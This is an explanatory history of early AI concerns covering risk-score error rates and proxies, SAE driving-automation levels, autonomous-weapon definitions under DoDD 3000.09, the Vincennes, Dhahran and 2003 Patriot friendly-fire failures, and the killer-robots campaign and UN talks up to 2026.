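# Algorithmic bias, self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons: the early cases behind public concern about AI

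## The three kinds of system and what it means to understand them

Before chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, much of the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) was about algorithmic bias, self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons. Algorithmic bias is systematic error in a scoring or recognition system that affects one group of people more than another. The car accidents happened while software was steering and braking. An autonomous weapon picks out and attacks targets by itself after a person has switched it on. The cases run from air-defence failures in 1988 to the restrictions on driverless taxis and the arms-control talks of November 2026.

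A risk score, a robotaxi and a missile each turn measurements into a classification that the system or a person then acts on, although the three share almost no hardware. In each field, organisations put systems into service before anyone could reliably predict how they would behave.

### Scores and thresholds

A scoring system takes facts about a person, such as age, past arrests or missed payments, and combines them into a number. The organisation using the score picks a threshold and treats people above it differently. A court may hold them before trial, a bank may refuse them a loan, or a welfare agency may open an investigation. Face recognition software works similarly. It converts each photograph into a list of numbers, measures how similar two lists are, and reports a match when the similarity passes a set threshold.

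Any such threshold produces two kinds of mistake. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 will be arrested again within two years, and a score labels some of the group high risk.

| | Flagged as high risk | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not arrested again | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people who have the trait, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system wrongly flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom it misses, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the trait, here 160 of 240, or about 67%. The score is right for 880 people in 1,000. A vendor could advertise that figure, but it is less impressive than it sounds because a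 system that flagged nobody would be right for 800.

Someone who will never reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge looking at a defendant whom the system has already flagged needs the predictive value, and that depends on the base rate as well as on the quality of the score. If *b* is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then

predictive value = (1 − FNR) × *b* / [(1 − FNR) × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)].

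If the base rate falls to 2% and both error rates stay the same, the system flags 16 people correctly and 98 wrongly, so its predictive value drops to 14%. Software that searches for something rare, such as a fraudulent claim among honest ones or a hostile missile among friendly aircraft, can therefore have low error rates even though most of its alarms are false. In a group with a base rate of 50%, the same error rates give a predictive value of 89%. Such a score treats the two groups equally by error rate but not by predictive value, and the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use, grew out of that ambiguity.

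Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the court lowers it so that the score flags 180 of the 200 people with the trait and 200 of the 800 without it. The false negative rate halves to 10%, the false positive rate rises to 25%, and fewer than half of the flagged people have the trait. Choosing between the two thresholds requires deciding which error is worse, which cannot be determined from the data.

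The table also uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes, which are what a court wants to know about. The two differ because police do not catch every offender and sometimes arrest innocent people. A measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters is called a proxy. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classes this kind of problem as a failure of specification, in which the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer intended. Its example is social media, where companies used engagement as a measure of entertainment and their software then recommended conspiracy theories, because those engage people too.

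### Detecting, predicting and planning

Software that drives a car works through a longer chain of steps. Cameras, radar and, on many vehicles, laser scanners detect an object. The software classifies it as a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else, predicts where it will be over the next few seconds, and plans a path that avoids it. The steering and brakes carry out the plan, and the cycle repeats many times a second. An early mistake carries into the later steps. If the software takes a pedestrian for a signpost, it will predict no movement and may plan a path through the spot where the pedestrian is about to step. Some newer systems use a single neural network trained to go from camera images to a path, which makes it harder for an investigator to find the step that failed.

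Engineers of self-driving cars must also set a threshold for how sure the software has to be before it brakes. Arnold and Toner imagine a taxi company that trains its cars to slow down for human faces near the windshield. The engineers confirm that this works by stepping in front of the cars on a test range. After the company releases the update, the cars brake for a singer's face on bus advertisements, causing thousands of collisions.

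SAE International, an engineering standards body, maintains a scale of six levels, from 0 to 5, that determines who counts as the driver. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance: the software steers, controls speed or does both, while a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. SAE's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) states, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with both feet off the pedals. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, quotes SAE's definition of these as systems that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. At Level 3 a person must still take over when prompted, which is not required at Levels 4 and 5.

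An automated driving system below Level 5 works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for motorway traffic jams and another for a single neighbourhood in good weather, and treats a developer's statement of level and domain as a promise to the public. The difference between levels can be invisible from outside the car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives "traffic jam assist" as an example of Level 2, and SAE's chart lists a "traffic jam chauffeur" at Level 3. Both move the car through slow traffic, but the person behind the wheel must keep watching only when using the Level 2 feature.

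These levels describe what a person is supposed to do. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. The taxonomy assigns this duty but does not show that people can perform it. People pay less attention when they supervise a machine that rarely fails, which researchers call automation complacency. Greater reliability can make this worse, because a supervisor who has seen no fault for months has little reason to expect one. Test versions of automated driving systems often depend on a human supervisor, as did the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

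### Sensing, matching and attacking

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The definition includes a weapon that an operator watches and can stop, as long as it would attack if the operator did nothing.

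An autonomous weapon's sensors collect data, and its software compares the data with a target profile, a general description of what to attack. The profile might be the shape of a military vehicle or the movement of a person, according to *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). If the match is close enough, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when.

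In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari points out that people still choose the category of target beforehand, build the profile and set the confidence that a match must reach. That confidence level is a threshold like the court's, with different consequences. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area to detect radar, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. It dives on a match and breaks off if the radar goes silent. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, can instead learn the characteristics of a type of target before the strike and match its camera images against them. Sari notes that it classifies targets by proxy features such as shape, because a camera cannot detect an object's legal status.

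The American directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which need not be zero. It also states that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets.

A targeting support system proposes targets to people, who decide whether to attack. The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the particular target. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects one tank or a particular formation of tanks and leaves the aiming to the weapon. It is autonomous if the operator names a model of tank and lets the weapon find examples. A United Nations expert group made nearly the same distinction in September 2026. Its chair stated for the record that the classification depends on a weapon's capability, not its intended purpose.

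In practice, the boundary between targeting support systems and autonomous weapons is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because it depends on how much the human actually decides. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, supervision requires awareness of the situation, enough time and some means of intervening, and even then it can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. An officer who approves every suggestion after a glance is formally using a targeting support system, even though the officer contributes little to the decision. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information often does not establish how far humans took part in a given attack.

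### Fixed rules and trained models

Some of the best-known cases involved no machine learning. In a rule-based system, people write down the conditions, such as treating an object as a missile if it flies at a certain speed along a certain kind of path. In a trained system, developers supply examples and a goal, and a training procedure adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 used written rules to classify objects. Australia's "Robodebt" welfare scheme relied on little more than dividing a year's income evenly across its fortnights. Such automation dates back at least to the late 1950s, when SAGE, an American air-defence network, turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach them (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2021).

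One could fairly object that such systems don't belong in a history of concern about AI, because a bad rule is a bad policy and the computer only applied it quickly. Trained systems do present a separate difficulty, because nobody wrote down the reasons for their outputs. Arnold and Toner warn that trained systems are especially likely to malfunction when conditions differ, even subtly, from those of training, a problem known as distributional shift. The ICRC (2026) is most concerned about weapons whose learned functioning can change after activation, because the user then cannot predict or explain what they will do.

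These systems are usually defined by the task they perform, whatever technique they use. The Congressional Research Service notes that American definitions of autonomous weapons rest on the operator's role rather than on technological sophistication, and the United States has defended that choice at the United Nations by arguing that technical criteria go out of date. A person with a wrongful debt or a pilot with a missile approaching faces the same problem whichever technique produced it. The older cases also show that people can know every line of a rule they wrote and still not foresee the circumstances in which it will be applied. The technique does matter when a system needs fixing, because an engineer can rewrite one faulty rule and trace much of the effect, while retraining a model to correct one error may change its behaviour elsewhere.

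### The gap between deployment and understanding

Sari gives a usable standard for understanding a system. The operator should be able to predict how it will perform a task and explain afterwards how it did so. This differs from being able to read its inner workings. A bank may predict fairly accurately how often an opaque model will be wrong about applicants like last year's. An official may read a one-page rule without foreseeing whom it will harm. The gap between deployment and understanding is the difference between the conditions in which people use a system and those in which its makers, operators or overseers can predict its behaviour.

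Governments disagree about how well people should be required to understand autonomous weapons. A draft before the United Nations expert group in August 2026 would have required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep those words. The final text omitted them after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to the draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It kept a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances", according to the chair's account in the United Nations record of the following week.

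We can measure the gap in a particular case by asking what people had tested, what differed in use, who could see the failure, and whether the repair worked.

A test covers only some of the conditions a system may meet, and a good result may be poor evidence of how the system will perform in others. Arnold and Toner imagine a phone app that detects skin cancer with high accuracy in field trials. Its developers drew their data mainly from northern Europe, and the app performs much worse on dark skin.

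A system may be used under conditions that differ from those in its tests. It may encounter new kinds of people or weather, someone may apply its score to a decision it wasn't designed for, or its operators may stop paying attention. The Department of Defense requires a regime for monitoring changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" before it fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. Few of the civilian systems in the early cases were subject to a comparable rule.

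Some failures are also harder to see than others. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its own records can't show which refusals were false positives. Rejected applicants know only their own results, which aren't enough to reveal a pattern. Finding the pattern often takes an audit, in which people outside the team that built the system test it, or statistics gathered for another purpose. In the story of the skin-cancer app, public health researchers notice the problem only after some years, when late-stage diagnoses among Black patients rise.

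A repair may fix the fault that people found and leave related faults in place. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a power company's software shuts down plants after receiving false market data, so the company adds a filter for bad data. A few months later, during a heat wave, the software receives accurate data but runs the turbines until they break, because nobody had programmed it to account for wear. The American directive is meant to catch later failures of this kind. It requires new tests after any change to a fielded weapon, and a new senior review when an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

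## Air-defence failures before machine learning, 1988 to 2003

Armed forces automated air defence decades before machine learning became practical, because a crew may have only minutes or seconds to decide whether an approaching object is hostile. Official inquiries into failures in 1988, 1991 and 2003 recorded in detail what the computers displayed and how the operators responded. People had written the rules that all these systems followed. The crews could fire on a harmless aircraft (a false positive) or let a hostile missile through (a false negative), the same two kinds of mistake that a court can make when using a risk score.

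### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that linked a long-range radar to computers and displays and could track many objects at once. The crew, not Aegis, judged what type of aircraft it was tracking, using the system's data, and the captain, Will Rogers, decided whether to fire.

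When the airliner took off, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airport at Bandar Abbas, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, so its departure did not match the airline timetable on board the ship. An operator labelled its radar track as unknown and presumed to be hostile.

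About three minutes after Flight 655 took off, the ship's identification supervisor reported an F-14. He was using identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a radio query to an aircraft, whose transponder answers with a code. The airliner answered throughout in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use, but his console briefly displayed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) traced the probable cause of this reading to the way the console worked. When the supervisor selected the airliner's track, the console began querying the area around Bandar Abbas. The marker on his screen then followed the airliner, but the queried area had to be moved by hand, and he left it over the airport for almost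 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The central Aegis computer never attached a Mode II reply to Flight 655, but another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large display.

Analysts later compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's reports.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
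|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III throughout | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Altitude around launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Manoeuvring into an attack position |

The false report of a descent came from the officers' own team. In the last half-minute before the captain's decision, a petty officer who coordinated tactical information began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing steadily. The captain was watching the large screens, which could not show altitude in real time. His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on a console in front of him but did not check it, because he trusted the men making the reports.

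Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that the petty officer might have confused range with altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that they are under attack unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. Both explanations are inferences about the crew's thinking, but the climb is well established because the tapes match testimony from the nearby frigate USS *Sides*. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner did pass through that altitude, but while falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

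The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry also counted radio challenges by American ships in the Gulf over the preceding month. Of 150 challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The suspicious aircraft a crew had encountered would therefore have been almost all military, even though more than 1,700 commercial flights crossed the region in a week.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, wrote that the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching during a gun battle and ignoring warnings. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Fogarty concluded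 that Rogers acted prudently given what he had heard, but might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

Crowe's own first public account was mistaken, and the recordings made it possible to correct it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statements that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor with Fogarty's findings that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

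The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The design, however, kept altitude off the screens the captain used and let the IFF query drift away from the aircraft it was meant to identify. Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider both features. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to change the displays and to test operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody faced disciplinary action, and Carlucci withdrew a letter of censure that Crist had issued to the air-warfare adviser.

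### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriots, mobile American air-defence missiles, was protecting the air base there and did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced the failure to a small rounding error.

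Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected crews to move a battery often and run it for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia the Army kept batteries in fixed positions for days and used them against Scuds travelling at about five times the speed of sound.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed only what it found inside a small region around that point, called the range gate. An object inside the gate counted as a confirmed Scud. If the computer put the gate in the wrong place, the radar ignored the real missile.

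The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by one-tenth. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals. Its binary form runs 0.000110011001100… without end. The Patriot's computer, based on a 1970s design, stored numbers in registers of 24 binary digits and dropped any digits that did not fit. If one-tenth is cut off after 23 binary places, it becomes 838,860/8,388,608, which is too small by about 0.000000095. Each tick of the clock therefore lost about a tenth of a millionth of a second.

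In 100 hours the clock ticked 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the accumulated error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

This matches GAO's figure of 0.3433 seconds. The range gate shifts by roughly the time error multiplied by the missile's speed. The shift is 687 metres at about 2,000 metres per second, the speed that GAO's distances imply, and about 575 metres at 3,750 miles per hour, the lower speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud.

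| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

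On 11 February the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Israeli crews had collected the data by attaching recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had declined to use such recorders for fear that they would shut the system down unexpectedly. The office released a correction on 16 February, but it did not work out how long a battery could safely run, although a simple extrapolation from the Israeli data would have given the 20-hour limit.

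On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software, delayed by wartime transport, reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

GAO checked the Army's correction by repeating the calculations, and the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that might appear over long periods. The repair dealt with the clock and did not affect whether the Patriot could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft.

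### Friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two aircraft from their own side and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, the Patriot's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's IFF, got no answer and fired, believing they were defending themselves.

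The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the aircraft fit the rule. The Patriot classified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based these criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria very broad. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

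Two identification channels might have saved the Tornado, but both failed. Its encrypted IFF, Mode 4, had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other air traffic. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, though a person still launched the missile.

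The UK Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. John Hawley, a human-factors researcher at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the British one is the better guide to this incident because it comes from an inquiry that had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements.

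U.S. Central Command emphasised the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules among eight contributory factors. Another was the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

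On 2 April, Patriots shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who had named the Patriot as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home (UPI, 2003). The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to the Central Command summary quoted in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which ordered the targeted battery to launch status. The summary gave no reason for the misclassification. A second battery's report is weak confirmation if both batteries apply the same rules to similar radar data. The findings took more than 20 months to appear, Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

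Between those two incidents, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but killed nobody.

### Success against missiles and failure with aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, examined all three incidents and identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Air-defence systems did not share enough information to give crews a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war in which friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

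The Board nevertheless judged the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the Board considered the ninth a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

Hawley reached a less favourable figure from the same engagements. American units had carried out 11, and two of them hit friendly aircraft, or 18%, as Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reported. (MANPRINT was the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

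The two assessments are compatible because they measure different things. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. The rate for aircraft that came within range of a battery must have been higher, but still very low. There were only nine enemy missiles, however, so two mistakes lowered the predictive value of a decision to fire to 9 in 11, or 82%. Had Iraq fired 90 missiles, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2% of engagements. A system tuned for massed attack can therefore look much less reliable in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft than in the war its designers imagined.

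Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that the Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem and the Army did not cover it in training. Testers assumed that operators would compensate, and nobody checked whether they could. Over 25 years, engineers automated more of the system and operators became its supervisors, but their training still consisted largely of rote drills. The Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 strengthened operators' trust in it.

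Hawley attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias, a problem related to the complacency that later affected people supervising self-driving cars. His account is an expert's reconstruction based on inquiry documents, interviews and observation of crews, and he could not measure what the operators were thinking. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry independently described crews trained to trust the system.

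The Board recommended giving operators more control. People already made the identification on the *Vincennes*, and they overrode correct data because of a mistaken belief. The Patriot crews accepted a mistaken classification from a computer. Requiring a human decision protects against errors like the Patriot crews' only if the person has independent information and time to use it, and it does not protect against errors like the one on the *Vincennes*. The Patriot's managers could have learned this from the Navy, since specialists had discussed the *Vincennes* widely, but Hawley found no mention of the case in the Patriot's human-factors documents.

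The Army's fixes after 2003 included new software and a coordination centre modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers, meant to give crews a fuller picture. In an operational test of the package, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews were poorly trained, so it was hard to tell how much the equipment was to blame. Hawley reports that the request to release the software mostly ignored the human-performance problems. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, five years after his study.

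### Later friendly-fire incidents

In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that the Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025. According to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), the ship had mistaken the jet for a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen. The mistake resembles the one near Karbala in 2003, but the two may have had different causes, because faulty software, a missing IFF reply or a crew's misreading of good data can all lead to a similar misidentification.

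The evidence for a repeat is weaker still in Kuwait, where friendly fire brought down three American F-15s on 1 March 2026 without killing anyone. Both governments acknowledged this, but neither had explained it as of 5 March. New Lines Magazine said the general view was that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, but it also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report in which anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If a fighter pilot fired, the Patriot's classification rules did not cause the incident. The magazine presented the incident as a warning about AI, but conceded that the cause might be software, human error or both, and that the public might never learn which.

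Commentators have also reclassified older cases in this way. *Incident 445* in the AI Incident Database lists the 2003 shootdown of White's aircraft as harm from an AI system, and wrongly attributes the Army's Patriot to the Navy.

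## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2018

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 led to official inquiries but not to a public campaign. A campaign against autonomous weapons began almost a decade later, and its organisers worried mainly about weapons that armed forces had not yet built. Because they had no victims to describe, they relied on forecasts, law and moral philosophy, and later on a short fiction film. By contrast, public concern about risk scores and self-driving cars mostly grew after reporters, researchers or crash investigators had documented harm.

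Academics raised the subject first. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro, and the physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The subject reached a wider public on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report on "killer robots". In its announcement, Human Rights Watch (2012) urged governments to ban these "future weapons" pre-emptively. It argued that the machines would lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians, and that the law would be a weaker deterrent if nobody could be held accountable for the machines' actions.

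Some military and robotics experts expected such weapons within 20 to 30 years, according to the summary in Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity*. Robohub's *Losing Humanity* (2012) stated that a human operator still authorised every strike by a military robot. That was a fair description of armed drones, but some other weapons already needed less supervision. The Harpy was in service, and many warships carried the Phalanx, an American gun that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it on. Human Rights Watch treated such defences as precursors of the weapons it wanted to ban.

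### Directive 3000.09

On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons. The interval was too short for the report to have prompted the directive. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

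This test does not require a person to approve each attack. With a guided bomb, the human judgment may be the choice of which building to hit. With a Phalanx, it may be the decision that the ship is in enough danger to turn the gun on. American diplomats have defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. But an outsider cannot use the test to say that a particular design has failed it.

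The directive's practical effect comes from its approval rules. Some uses go through the Pentagon's ordinary procedures for buying weapons. Others need a senior review. Two under secretaries and one of the two top officers of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before fielding. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) revised the list of uses.

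| Type and use of weapon | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets chosen by an operator | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attack | Ordinary approval, except for selecting people as targets | Ordinary approval, against objects only |
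| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Ordinary approval, against objects only |
| Autonomous jamming and other non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| Other autonomous weapons, including any that select people as targets | Senior review | Senior review |

Neither version bans a type of weapon outright, so even a machine designed to target people could go into service if it passed the review. The 2012 reviewers had to confirm that the weapon would finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. They also needed a legal review and results from realistic tests that accounted for what an enemy might do. Waivers for urgent military need could not cover the legal review. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, in a provision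 AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

A narrower rule in the 2012 directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft from choosing new targets by itself if the aircraft lost contact with its operator.

The exemption for supervised defences is harder to reconcile with the events of 2003. It fits a Patriot battery in automatic mode guarding a base against a volley of missiles, and Patriots had caused the best-documented deaths from automated targeting. The directive required readable displays, feedback on what the system was doing and training in its limitations, all of which the Patriot crews had lacked to some degree. But it left checking those requirements to the ordinary procedures under which the Army had fielded the Patriot.

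The 2012 directive would have expired after ten years. The Pentagon amended it in 2017 and reissued it in January 2023, when an official quoted by DoD ManTech called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". The 2023 version added the department's ethical principles for AI and a standing working group. It kept the wording of the human-judgment test, which CNAS (2023) described as a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity.

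The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. The International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* noted that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the process has ever stopped a weapon.

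On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered another update to the directive within 90 days, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the 2012 text had already required the Pentagon to renew, cancel or recertify it within five years. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to a *Washington Post* story summarised in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*.

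Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the human-judgment test into its draft of the annual defence bill, with some of the detail critics had wanted. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a weapon would need human supervision, a way for people to intervene or stop it, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. Such a collection would have saved Hawley much of the work of reconstructing the Patriot cases. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

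### The coalition and the first United Nations talks

In April 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Several of its leaders had worked on the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel landmines, including Jody Williams, who shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize for her work on it. The landmines campaign could point to people who had already lost limbs, so a closer precedent was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed to before any army had used them widely.

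Announcing the launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) argued that a ban had to come before investment and new military doctrine made the weapons impossible to stop. This is a sound reason to act early, because an army that has built its plans around a weapon will resist giving it up. Acting early also meant that governments had to negotiate about machines whose error rates nobody could measure.

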